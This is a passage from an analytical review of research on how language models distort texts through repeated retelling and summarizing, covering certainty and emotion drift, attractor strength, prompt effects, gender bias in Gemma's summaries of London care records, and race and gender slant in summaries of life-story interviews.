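Ghafouri and Ferrara use the term "certainty inflation" for their finding that the model drops hedges and states tentative claims as plain facts. Their evidence from the library article is thin. In the article's two hedges, a councilman thought the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about other priorities. Certainty inflation occurs only if the model keeps the claim and drops the hedge. If it drops the whole sentence about the budget, that is an omission, which leaves the reader uninformed but not misled about how certain the claim was. Claims in the article had the same half-life as hedges, one relay, but the two were counted separately, so the counts can't show how often a claim survived without its hedge.

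A second experiment tested certainty directly. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight. In the most cautious text, the link with weight was "speculative", and in the most extreme, weight loss was a "biological certainty". They scored each text's assertiveness from 0 to 10, where 0 means very heavily hedged, and then ran 100 chains of 100 retellings from each one.

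| Texts | Score at the start | Change after 100 relays |
|---|---|---|
| The four most hedged | 2.4 to 4.1 | Up by 0.51 to 1.78 |
| The five most assertive | 5.8 to 7.2 | Down by 1.29 to 2.60 |

All ten ended near 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60, 12.5% of its original size. Ghafouri and Ferrara also report that the variance fell by 98.5%, which is the same result in squared units, since 0.125² is about 0.016.

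The three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average, while the two most hedged gained only 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than excessive caution. A simpler explanation is that every text moves the same fraction of the way toward the attractor at 4.4, so texts that start further away move more. The most assertive text started about 2.8 points above 4.4, and the most hedged started about 2 points below it. The ratio of these distances (1.4) is close to the ratio of the average changes (1.3), so there may be no special penalty for overclaiming.

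Certainty inflation is compatible with confident texts becoming less confident if the direction of change depends on the source. Retelling would then move texts toward the attractor, making cautious ones more certain and confident ones less so. This is regression to the typical, as in Xu and Griffiths's equations, and "certainty inflation" describes only its effect on careful writing. A doctor's note that someone "may have" an illness would be at risk of sounding more definite, while a gushing job reference would become more restrained.

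The average signed error over a mixed set of documents could be zero, as with the middling model in the care-hours example, so researchers testing for this need to separate cautious sources from confident ones.

A score for a whole text also misses what happens to each sentence in it. A summary of Mrs Doyle's record could have a moderate tone overall and still turn her possible Parkinson's disease into a definite diagnosis. And Ghafouri and Ferrara scored certainty only at every tenth relay, so the experiment leaves open how far a text moves in a single summary. (Human readers found the relayed sweetener texts more credible than the originals, whichever end of the scale they had started from.)

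### Emotions fade, then turn hopeful

To study emotions, Ghafouri and Ferrara used invented social media posts in which someone leaves a job, starts another and moves to a new city. The five posts in the first set gave the same facts with increasing emotional intensity, from a flat announcement to one in capital letters about shaking and crying. A language model rated the intensity of each text from 1 to 7.

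| Post | Before | After 100 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Very low intensity | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

In this experiment, every text moved in the same direction, unlike in the certainty experiment. Even the flattest post became flatter. The distortion was systematic, with an average signed error of about −2 points.

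The high-intensity post, whose writer was both "thrilled" and "terrified", also ended up calmer than the low-intensity one and went from clearly positive to slightly negative. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the relays removed the happy context from its strong words and left something that read like distress. There was only one post for each level, so it is hard to know whether this would happen to other people who are thrilled and terrified or was due to this post's wording.

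The second set of posts expressed five emotions. After 100 relays, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the final text back to Gemini and told it to share the text with a human reader. A model judged which of the five emotions best described the text each time.

| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 relays | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
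| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The anxiety in the anxious post survived a hundred relays between models almost perfectly, then mostly disappeared in a single rewrite for human readers. This rewrite came across as mainly hopeful in 55% of the chains that began with the anxious post and 37% of those that began with the angry post. The same step barely changed the number of facts in the library article, from 8.7 to 8.8.

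Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that a model trained to be helpful treats "helpful" as "positive" when it writes for people. They did not test this explanation, but the result matters either way, because rewriting for a human reader is the step most like ordinary summarizing. An official who reads about an anxious person needs to know about the anxiety. However, the text Gemini rewrote had already been through 100 relays, and Gemini might have treated the original post differently.

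Disgust survived poorly from the start, as it had in the human retellings that Breithaupt and colleagues collected. The judge classified 61% of the disgusted posts as hopeful by the hundredth relay. That figure probably exaggerates the change, because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions even when a text no longer expressed any. On a separate scale from very negative to very positive, the disgusted posts moved from the bottom to about the middle, which looks more like neutrality than hope.

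These results seem to contradict the earlier ones on ChatGPT, which kept more bad news than good. The models are three years apart, which may explain the difference. The experiments also measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted the events that ChatGPT kept, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the tone. A summary could keep both of Mrs Doyle's falls and add that she is settling well into using her walking frame. It would be biased toward both negative facts and a positive tone, and the two biases would not cancel out.

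None of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts was a record of a person's life. The posts about changing jobs come closest, but they are short, invented and written to display one emotion. Real records have more facts to choose from, mix emotions and concern people the model may stereotype. Every relay also used the same model and instruction. The experiments show that these distortions can occur, but the survival rates and the figure of 4.4 should not be applied to interviews or care notes.

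### Measuring the strength of an attractor

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 20 texts by human writers through chains of 50 steps. Each chain used one of six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. A program measured each text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

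To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues plot each property's value at the end of the chain against its value at the start and fit a straight line:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

The attractor is the value *l* that the chain leaves unchanged, so setting the starting and final values to *l* gives *l* = *I*/(1 − *s*). As in Xu and Griffiths's formula for human retellers, the chain multiplies the distance from the attractor by a constant, here *s* for every 50 steps. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − *s*. A strength of 0 means the starting differences between texts remain at the end, and a strength of 1 means they have vanished.

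Suppose one text's positivity goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and another's goes from −0.4 to 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3, so *s* is 0.25 and the strength is 0.75. The intercept *I* is 0.3, which puts the attractor at 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. By the same reasoning, the sweetener texts, whose range shrank to 12.5% of its original size, had an attractor with a strength of roughly 0.87.

Perez and colleagues interpret their results more cautiously than Xu and Griffiths interpret theirs. They do not assume that a language model has priors as people do, and only describe what the texts are like after repeated retelling.

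Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor, although some were weak. Toxicity had the strongest, and texts quickly lost almost all of it. Strength also depended heavily on the instruction. Attractors were strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. With rephrasing, the spread of positivity scores changed little. Summarizing is presumably closest to rephrasing, so a faithful summary should drift less than the output of the more creative tasks.

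The models changed texts in different ways. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made them shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. The smaller Llama's attractor for positivity was lower than those of four other models. Two councils using different products could therefore get summaries distorted in different ways, and testing one product would not reliably show how the other behaves.

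Perez and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length, raised the one for difficulty, and seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. This is the main reason to doubt that a model's biases come only from its pretraining text.

In many of these chains, unlike in the ChatGPT experiment, the texts kept changing well after the first step. The different instructions probably explain most of this difference. A model told to shorten a story can do most of the cutting in the first step, while a model told to continue one writes something new at every step. Later change was less common with the rephrasing instruction. Perez and colleagues give an example in which testing only one step would mislead a buyer comparing models. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's first outputs were less toxic than those of the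 smaller Llama, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

None of the four measurements, like the measures of emotional tone in human retellings, would show whether a text is still true.

### Do the instructions produce the results?

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the research that uses groups of language models to imitate human society, and propose six requirements for such experiments, abbreviated PIMMUR. One requirement, Minimal-Control, is that the instructions should not push the models toward the result. In an earlier simulation of fake news, the prompt told the models to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing beliefs. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of models that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

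Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem, but with the opposite effect, in Liu and colleagues' telephone game experiment, where the instruction was to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". They reran the experiment on GPT-3.5 with the same 20 texts, 15 retellings per chain and five runs per text. One condition kept the original instruction, a second removed the request for accuracy, and a third asked for inaccuracy. After each retelling, a program scored how similar the message was in meaning to the original.

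Without the request for accuracy, similarity fell significantly faster, with a reported coefficient of 0.011 for the difference. The instruction had therefore been reducing distortion. This suggests that, at least for GPT-3.5, the distortion in these chains was not merely an artifact of leading prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between chains with no request for accuracy and chains with a request for inaccuracy (*p* = 0.079). The two may still differ substantially. The estimated difference was 0.044, four times the difference that was significant in the other comparison, but the estimate was much less precise.

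The objection has some force against Ghafouri and Ferrara, who asked for "the important parts" a hundred times. A model that follows that instruction will leave things out, so losing two-thirds of an article's details is not necessarily a mistake. But they didn't tell the model which parts were important, how confident to sound or whether to make an anxious post more cheerful for human readers, so those choices came from the model. Similarly, Acerbi and Stubbersfield told ChatGPT it could omit information but gave it no hint about stereotypes.

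Zhou and colleagues also exempt studies of what machines do that don't claim the machines behave like people. The claim that ChatGPT's biases are "human-like" is therefore open to their criticism, since the model was not retelling the stories from memory, but the claim that it kept more stereotypical details is not affected. Like ChatGPT in these experiments, a summarizer in a council office works from a text it is given and follows an instruction that somebody else wrote.

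Zhou and colleagues also require that models not know what the experiment is about, which will be hard to ensure for anyone who repeats the stereotype test on a current model. In the latest version of their review, newer models could work this out from the instructions alone in about 65% of cases. Kashima's story has also been in print since 2000, so a model might recognize it as a test of gender stereotypes. It might then keep the wife's drinks with her friends in its retelling, but behave differently when summarizing a real woman's file.

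If asking for accuracy slows the drift, a better prompt may be a partial remedy. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that distortion built up over chains of translations but that careful prompting reduced it. These experiments don't show whether prompting also makes a summarizer treat people equally, because they all compared how well different facts from the same text survived. A model could become more accurate about everyone and still be more accurate about men than about women.

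## Care records of 617 older people with the gender swapped

Rickman's study of care records tests whether a model that summarizes competently can still treat men and women differently. The records describe real people, aged 82.5 on average, whom social workers at a London council assessed between 2010 and 2020. *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, calls the study the first to measure gender bias in models' summaries of real care records.

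### Making two versions of one person

When social workers assess someone's care needs, they write a short "pen portrait" of the person. Rickman began with the files of 3,046 older people and kept the 2,030 portraits that had at least 200 words. Rickman then removed duplicates, portraits that would make no sense for the other sex, and portraits over 500 words. The upper limit was necessary because the confidential records had to stay on a secure machine whose graphics card ran out of memory on longer texts.

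Llama 3 first copied each remaining portrait, correcting spelling, punctuation and typing errors. It then rewrote the corrected copy with the gender swapped, so that an "older lady" with dementia became an "older gentleman". If it had swapped the raw portrait instead, only the original version would have kept the social worker's typing errors, and those errors might have affected the summaries. After a check that the two versions matched in length, sentence by sentence, 617 pairs remained, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

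Four models summarized both versions of each record. Google's Gemma, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion, dated from 2024. BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Each model summarized each version six times, with limits of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens and then with no limit. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

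### Three ways to compare the summaries

Rickman's first measure was sentiment, which is how positive or negative a program rates the tone of a text. These programs may have a gender bias of their own, so Rickman began by testing three of them on the original portraits. The two versions of a portrait differ only in gender, so they should get the same score. One program, based on a language model called DistilBERT, scored the male versions about 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was tiny but far too consistent to be chance. Rickman discarded the program because it would have found gender bias even in a summarizer that copied its source exactly.

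The other two tools passed. SiEBERT, which was trained on reviews and social media posts, labels each sentence as positive or negative. Regard, a tool for detecting prejudice against demographic groups, gives a score between 0 and 1.

The second measure counts words on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language (such as "rude" or "excessive"). Llama 3 and Gemma searched the original portraits for suitable terms, and Rickman pruned the lists by hand. Both versions of a portrait contain these terms equally often, so an unbiased summarizer should use them about equally often too. If the women's summaries contain *f* of them and the men's contain *m*, the standard test for a difference is

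$$\chi^2 = \frac{(m-f)^2}{m+f}$$

Gemma used 14,391 physical health terms for women and 15,065 for men, which gives a chi-squared value of 15.4. If each word is an independent event, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

The third measure compares every word in the summaries. With thousands of words to test, a one-in-twenty standard would flag about 100 of every 2,000 by accident. Rickman therefore used a correction that raises the bar as the number of tests grows, and also required each word to pass a regression:

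$$\log E[\text{count}] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{male} + \text{(effect of the length limit)} + \text{(effect of the document)}$$

Here *male* is 1 for summaries of men and 0 for summaries of women, so $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of a word's frequency in summaries of men to its frequency in summaries of women. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, $\beta_1$ was 0.30, which gives a ratio of 1.35, so Gemma used the word about 35% more often for men.

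### Llama 3 passes and Gemma does not

In this table, a plus sign means that the women's summaries sounded more positive than the men's.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT | Themes with a significant difference | Words with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.0069 | +0.042 | Physical health, mental health and appearance, all higher for men | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 (not significant) | −0.0055 (not significant) | None | 0 |
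| BART | −0.0036 (borderline) | +0.0094 | Subjective language, higher for men | 21 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.010 | None | 2 |

Llama 3 summarized the male and female versions alike on every measure. Gemma, a model of the same generation and nearly the same size, showed more gender difference than either of the five-year-old benchmark models.

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender. These are some of the words it used unequally:

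| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| ability | 445 | 306 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The biggest gap between the summaries of women and men is in how they begin. Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. The table also shows smaller gaps in wording. Men are more often said to "require" care or be "unable" to do things, while women are more often said to manage "despite" their difficulties.

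Gemma's summaries of an 84-year-old living alone are one example. It said the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but wrote of the woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." The man's description is much like the falls summary of Mrs Doyle, and the woman's is much like the bridge summary.

Other pairs of summaries differ in how much they report. In one pair, the man's summary described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a serious fall and broke a bone in his neck, while the woman's summary mentioned only her situation and healthcare needs. Rickman classes both as inclusion bias, although the hospital example is close to linguistic bias because "health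 complications" covers the same three illnesses in vaguer words, but a reader could not identify any of them from that phrase.

Rickman sometimes claims more than the counts support. He lists "status" among the words Gemma used more for men, but the counts were 134 for women and 64 for men. He also reports that Gemma used more subjective language for men, but the totals were nearly equal, at 22,143 and 22,153. If Gemma simply made men sound more disabled, it should have used "able" more often for women, but it used the word more often for men. The counts best support a difference in directness. Gemma wrote that a man was able or unable to do something, but that a woman's "ability" was affected.

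The gender differences in the 2019 models did not follow a single pattern. BART used "disable" 18 times for women and never for men, whereas Gemma used "disabled" more often for men. BART also used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, but "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. T5's summaries of women were slightly more negative than its summaries of men on both sentiment tools, whereas Gemma's were more positive. A single stereotype that all the models learned from human writing would not explain these differences.

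BART also added a sentence to one woman's summary saying that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care. The matching man's summary had no such sentence. Overall, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven, so it is not statistically significant. Rickman points out that such wording could still matter a great deal to the woman whose care manager reads it.

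### Missing for women or invented for men?

If a man's summary names an illness and the matching woman's doesn't, the model either left it out for the woman or made it up for the man. To find out which, Rickman searched each summary for 54 medical terms and counted those that were not in its source.

The models invented 18 diagnoses, 11 in summaries of women and 7 in summaries of men. Rickman compares this with 1,599,264 opportunities, which is 54 terms multiplied by 29,616 summaries. That denominator makes the error rate look too low, because a term already in the source cannot count as an invention, and a model is unlikely to add an unrelated term, such as schizophrenia in a note about a broken hip. The rate per summary is easier to interpret. It is one invented diagnosis per 1,645 summaries, which is still very few.

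Gemma used 946 more physical and mental health terms for men than for women. All four models together invented only seven diagnoses for men, so nearly all the extra terms must have come from the records, and Gemma left more of them out when the record was about a woman. Checking the man's and woman's summaries separately for faithfulness would have found little wrong with either.

The search covers only diagnoses, so it would miss an invented argument with a carer. It would also miss a summary that turned Mrs Doyle's possible Parkinson's disease into a definite diagnosis, because the word "Parkinson's" is in her record.

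### How well the result holds up

The sentiment scores are the weakest part. Gemma's gender gap on Regard was 0.0069, about the same size as the built-in bias that disqualified the DistilBERT tool. On SiEBERT it was 0.042, meaning that roughly four more sentences in every hundred counted as positive for women. Removing the 50-token limit changed the scores more than gender did, raising them by 0.045 on Regard and lowering them by 0.084 on SiEBERT. The two tools' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.09), so the tools don't measure the same thing in a care summary.

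Gemma's sentiment gap is still hard to attribute to chance. Rickman built 1,000 datasets by drawing documents at random from the real one, and repeated the analysis on each. Gemma's gap was significant in all 1,000 on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. Llama 3's was significant in 40 and 32, fewer than the 50 or so expected by chance. BART and T5 fell in between. Their gaps disappeared under a method that accounts for similarities between summaries of the same document, while Gemma's remained.

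The gap is real, but it may not reflect a difference in tone. SiEBERT labels every sentence positive or negative, even neutral ones like "The text describes Mrs Smith's current living situation." If it tends to label such sentences positive, Gemma's tendency to describe the document would by itself make the women's summaries score as more positive.

Opening with a sentence about "the text" might also explain some of the missing health terms, because it leaves fewer words for diagnoses when the limit is tight. If this were the main cause, the gender gap should shrink as the limit rises. Rickman found no sign of that for sentiment, but the check pooled all four models and did not cover the health terms. One way to test the explanation would be to tell Gemma to describe the person and never the document, then count the health terms again. If the gap closed, adding that one-line instruction to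 the prompt would be enough to fix it.

I would trust the theme counts more than the sentiment scores, but the test behind them is too generous.

That test assumes that each word occurs independently, but a summary that lists someone's illnesses adds several terms at once, and each portrait is counted six times per gender. The 18 uses of "disabled" could come from as few as three portraits. If this made the counts four times as variable as the test assumes, Gemma's 15.4 for physical health would drop to about 3.9, right at the threshold, and its results for mental health (10.6) and appearance (8.6) would fall below it.

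A second run on different records best addresses this worry. Because the council's files are confidential, Rickman had language models write around 400 synthetic case notes that anyone could use. On these, Gemma again used significantly more physical and mental health terms for men, and again used the words "text" and "describe" more for women. Llama 3 again showed no significant difference. Synthetic notes are tidier than real ones, but a fluke in a handful of London records would not reappear in them.

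The differences within the quoted pairs could also be partly due to chance. Two summaries of the same woman's records would differ too, and Rickman picked the printed examples to illustrate the pattern. Summarizing each female version twice would show how large these chance differences are. The Llama 3 results provide a partial check, since its summaries also varied at random, but the same tests found no word whose use differed significantly between the male and female versions.

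Llama 3, the model that came out as unbiased, also corrected the portraits, swapped the genders and helped to write the word lists. Text it had already rewritten may have been easier for it to summarize. But if its swaps had introduced real differences between the paired texts, those differences should have appeared in its own summaries too, and they didn't. Its double role therefore casts some doubt on its perfect score, but much less on Gemma's poor one. Using a different model to prepare the texts would remove the doubt.

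The texts were also far shorter than a full care record, which can cover decades. Rickman replies that short texts made it possible to check that the two versions matched, and sees no compelling reason why length alone would change the gendered wording. That is reasonable for wording but less so for omissions. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, relayed arguments often lost more of their content when they appeared alongside others, and a model condensing twenty years of notes has to leave out nearly everything. The gender gap in omissions could be wider in summaries of full records, or narrower if only the most serious facts are kept for both men and women.

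### Google's reply and later tests

According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, Google said its teams would examine the findings and noted that the study had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out. The magazine also reports that Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes.

The objection that these models are old is fair, and it has become stronger since. Both 2024 models were small even then, and today's leading models are far more capable. But capability is a poor guide here, because Gemma did worse than models five years older, while Llama 3, from the same year, did fine. Anyone can also download Gemma and build a product on it, so an old version can stay in use after Google has replaced it. LSE notes that it is unclear which models councils use.

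That last detail got lost as the story spread. LSE wrote that language models, which over half of England's local authorities use, "may be introducing" gender bias. Technology Magazine then opened by claiming that the systems in those authorities are systematically underplaying women's health concerns, a claim nobody has tested. LSE also gave the number of comparisons as 29,616 pairs, double the real figure, and the magazine repeated the mistake.

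Other evidence on Llama 3 is mixed. Rickman cites work by Shan and colleagues in which it did better than Gemma on swap tests across a range of prompts, but also mentions a result in which it showed more gender bias when summarizing material from Wikipedia. The second result is hard to trace because the reference given for it is a general benchmark of news summarization. It is still plausible, since a model could treat men and women alike when summarizing their care needs but not when summarizing their careers.

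*HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, includes a gender-swap test of summaries, but that test reuses Steen and Markert's 683 news articles and has the model write one sentence about each. A model could pass it and still play down a woman's falls when summarizing her care records. For a closer replication, a council or its supplier could run the whole comparison on its own model, using the code and synthetic notes that Rickman (2024) published in *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc*. Rickman wants regulators to require such measurement for models used in long-term care, covering ethnicity and other protected traits as well as gender.

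### From wording to care

Rickman measured the wording of the summaries and found that Gemma described identical needs differently for men and women. The study doesn't show whether women would get less care as a result, because no care manager read the summaries and nobody's hours of care depended on them.

The average differences are small. Gemma used about one extra physical health term for men in every five or six summaries. "Unable" appeared about ten times per hundred summaries of men and seven or eight times per hundred summaries of women. But an average can hide a few large omissions among many harmless ones, such as the summary that left out a woman's broken neck.

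An error in a summary may not affect the decision, because social workers can correct what they read, and some say they have to. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes research, commissioned by the maker of the Magic Notes tool, in which practitioners reported inaccuracies and assumptions that took time to edit out. Someone who has just met Mrs Smith is well placed to notice that her summary is missing something. But Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who don't know the case, such as a manager deciding who gets a visit first, and they have nothing to compare the summary with. A later assessment in person should correct some false impressions, but it can't help a woman who is still waiting for it, and Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct them all.

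An experiment could measure the effect by giving real care managers these summaries and asking how urgently each person needs a visit. It should present both summaries as being about a woman, using the one Gemma wrote for Mrs Smith and the one it wrote for Mr Smith with the pronouns changed, because the managers may have gender biases of their own. Any difference in urgency would then come from Gemma's wording and choice of facts.

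## Life stories summarized for psychologists

People telling their life stories describe events and explain what those events meant to them, while a care note mostly records checkable facts, such as a fall or a diagnosis. A summary of a life story can keep the events but lose their meaning. Subbiah and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and psychologists, looked for this problem in interviews that psychologists had recorded to study how Americans make sense of their lives.

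Psychologists usually analyze such interviews by reading them closely, sometimes hundreds of pages for one study. Some also publish a positionality statement, which explains how their backgrounds may have affected what they noticed. In one, a white researcher in his late 60s mentions growing up in a segregated Midwestern city. A language model has no personal background to describe, so Subbiah and colleagues tried to measure its slant instead.

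### A life in seven sentences

The team used the first-year interviews from the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood, which began in 2008. Interviewers asked people to imagine their lives as a novel and describe it chapter by chapter, and the answers averaged about 3,000 words. Software found this part of the interview for 154 of the 163 people. About 64% of the participants were women, and 57% were white and 43% Black. The interviews aren't publicly available online, so they were very unlikely to be in the models' training data.

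Three small open models wrote the summaries: Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The team had agreed to keep the interviews on secure machines, which ruled out the leading commercial models. The team prompted each model to write five to seven sentences on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?" and then list the person's core values, which the team treated as themes. Each model summarized each interview five times.

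The paper prints one Llama 3.1 summary next to a person's summary of the same story. In the human version, a woman remembers her parents struggling for money and her two brothers' severe health problems. Training for her first job overwhelmed her so much that she didn't take it, and she and her future husband broke up for a while. Llama's version leaves all of this out. It describes a happy childhood, a career in which she "excelled" and a supportive husband, and it lists her themes as family, hard work, determination, gratitude, resilience, personal growth, simplicity and contentment. The human summary is much longer, which explains some of the omissions, but Llama's does include her interest in ballroom dancing.

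### Whose story changes most

Subbiah and colleagues compared each summary with its interview. One program counted shared words, and another, BERTScore, estimated how close the two texts were in meaning. They used word lists to score emotion, including how pleasant a word is and how much power it suggests. Another program scored warmth and competence, the two dimensions along which people stereotype groups, according to a well-known theory in social psychology.

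Most of these scores were higher in the summaries than in the interviews, whoever was speaking. This may be because speech is full of phrases like "you know" that carry little emotion, and summaries leave them out. It is therefore more useful to compare how much each score rose for different groups.

White men's stories became more positive than other people's and gained the most in competence. Black men's summaries gained warmth in all three models and dominance in both Llamas, but they often had the smallest increase in words about family. White women's summaries gained more words about leisure than Black women's, which emphasized work. Summaries shared about the same amount of wording with the interviews for every group, but Qwen's summaries of Black men were further in meaning from their interviews than its summaries of any other group.

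These comparisons involve different people telling different stories, so they are weaker evidence than a swap test. Suppose white men described their lives more flatly than everyone else. A model that wrote equally cheerful summaries of everybody would then raise white men's scores the most, without treating anyone differently because of race or gender.

### Adding one sentence about race and gender

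The team's second comparison deals with this problem. They ran the summaries again with one extra sentence in the prompt, such as "The interviewee is a Black man," always giving the person's real race and gender. The interview stayed the same, so a consistent change in the themes must have come from what the model did with that sentence. For each theme, the shift is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{n_{\text{stated}} - n_{\text{unstated}}}{N}$$

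Here *N* is the number of people in the group, and the other two terms are the numbers of people whose summaries contained the theme with and without the extra sentence. If "growth" appeared in the summaries of 14 of 30 men with the sentence and 20 without it, the shift would be −0.2.

When the prompt didn't state the speaker's identity, the models most often found themes of resilience, family and personal growth. Once the prompt included it, all three models found "self-awareness" or some form of "growth" less often for Black men. Llama 3.1 found "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama 3.2 found "perseverance" less often for Black women.

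With 20 themes, four groups and three models, there were 240 possible shifts, and about a dozen would look significant by chance at a 5% threshold. The single results for "hard work" and "perseverance" could easily be among them. The similar drop for Black men in all three models is much harder to attribute to chance, although the exact theme varied by model.

The shift may also understate large changes. The published formula counts a theme if it appears in any of a person's five summaries. A model that cut "resilience" from 90% of its summaries to 70% would still mention it at least once for nearly everyone, so the shift would be about −0.002. (The captions to the paper's charts describe averaging over the five runs, which would avoid this.)

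A drop in "growth" doesn't prove that the new summaries are less accurate, because the measure compares summaries only with other summaries, not with the interviews. The models might have overstated growth before and now overstate it less. Earlier research makes this less likely. Northwestern University's *Thinking of your life as a novel* (2015) describes a study by Dan McAdams, one of the psychologists on the team, in which Black adults told more strongly redemptive life stories than white adults did. In a redemptive story, something bad leads to something good. If the Black men in these interviews were similar, the models removed growth from the summaries of people who had talked about it a lot.

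Alternatively, the extra sentence may have changed what else was on the list. A model given the description "Black man" may add a value such as racial pride and drop "growth" to make room. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same interview four times, with a different combination of race and gender in the prompt each time. Subbiah and colleagues compared only the true description with no description.

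Some differences between groups were probably accurate. The models found "faith" more often in Black people's stories, and 71% of the Black participants called themselves very spiritual, compared with 26% of the white participants.

### Three raters and eight interviews

Three psychology students already working with the interviews (one doctoral student and two undergraduates) read eight of them in full, two from each group. They rated the summaries from 1 to 4 for accuracy, warmth and competence, and marked any stereotypes. These summaries came from the prompt without the extra sentence.

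| Rating | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women / men | 3.54 / 2.71 | 2.96 / 2.46 | 2.92 / 2.50 |
| Accuracy, white / Black | 3.33 / 2.92 | 2.54 / 2.88 | 2.71 / 2.71 |
| Competence, white / Black | 3.67 / 2.79 | 3.46 / 3.33 | 2.92 / 2.96 |
| Gender stereotypes, women / men | 8% / 33% | 8% / 25% | 12% / 33% |
| Racial stereotypes, white / Black | 0% / 21% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% |

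The clearest pattern is that summaries of men were less accurate and contained more gender stereotypes than summaries of women, whereas research on gender bias more often finds stereotypes about women. The pattern fits the team's view that the models handled men's emotions especially badly.

Pairs of raters gave the same score 58% of the time, and 74% of the time they at least agreed on whether a score belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for lucky agreement:

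$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the upper or lower half, kappa was 0.49, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. The students' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

Each percentage in the table depends on only four interviewees. If one of the three raters saw a stereotype in one of the four interviews, the score would be 8%. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may learn subtler biases, since the smallest model had the fewest stereotypes. They may be right, but these ratings are little evidence for it. Over all eight interviews, the gap between the two Llamas is about what one rater marking one more stereotype would produce, for both gender and race.

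The students also answered a question about important omissions, which would have been the most useful one for comparing groups. The team threw those answers out because the students thought the summaries were meant to cover the whole interview, when the models had seen only the part about life chapters. That left only the students' written comments. Even after removing comments that didn't apply to the life chapters, the team found a consistent complaint that the models omitted or glossed over painful events.

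### Why a death goes missing

The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. A summary of another interview mentioned the murder of the person's father matter-of-factly. One woman talked at length about being molested as a child, but her summary did not mention it. Three explanations are possible for such cases, and they call for different remedies.

One distortion is regression to a typical life story. Language models strongly tend to write stories that turn out well. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), stories of gradual decline made up 14.6% of the human sample but 1.3% of GPT-4's, while stories of steady rise made up 4.4% of the human sample and 13.0% of GPT-4's. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that narratives about people without citizenship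 default to a hero's journey, which is worrying for anyone who summarizes asylum interviews. If models assign higher probability to lives that go this way, their summaries should drift toward growth for the same reason that retellers in Xu and Griffiths's equations move an unusual age toward 80.

The expected plot is also very American. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* calls redemption a "master narrative" in the United States, a ready-made template for talking about hardship. This template suits some lives badly. *Beyond the redemptive self* argues that in old age, acceptance may make a better life story than redemption. Mrs Doyle need not have grown as a person because of her walking frame, her bad bath or her good bridge game.

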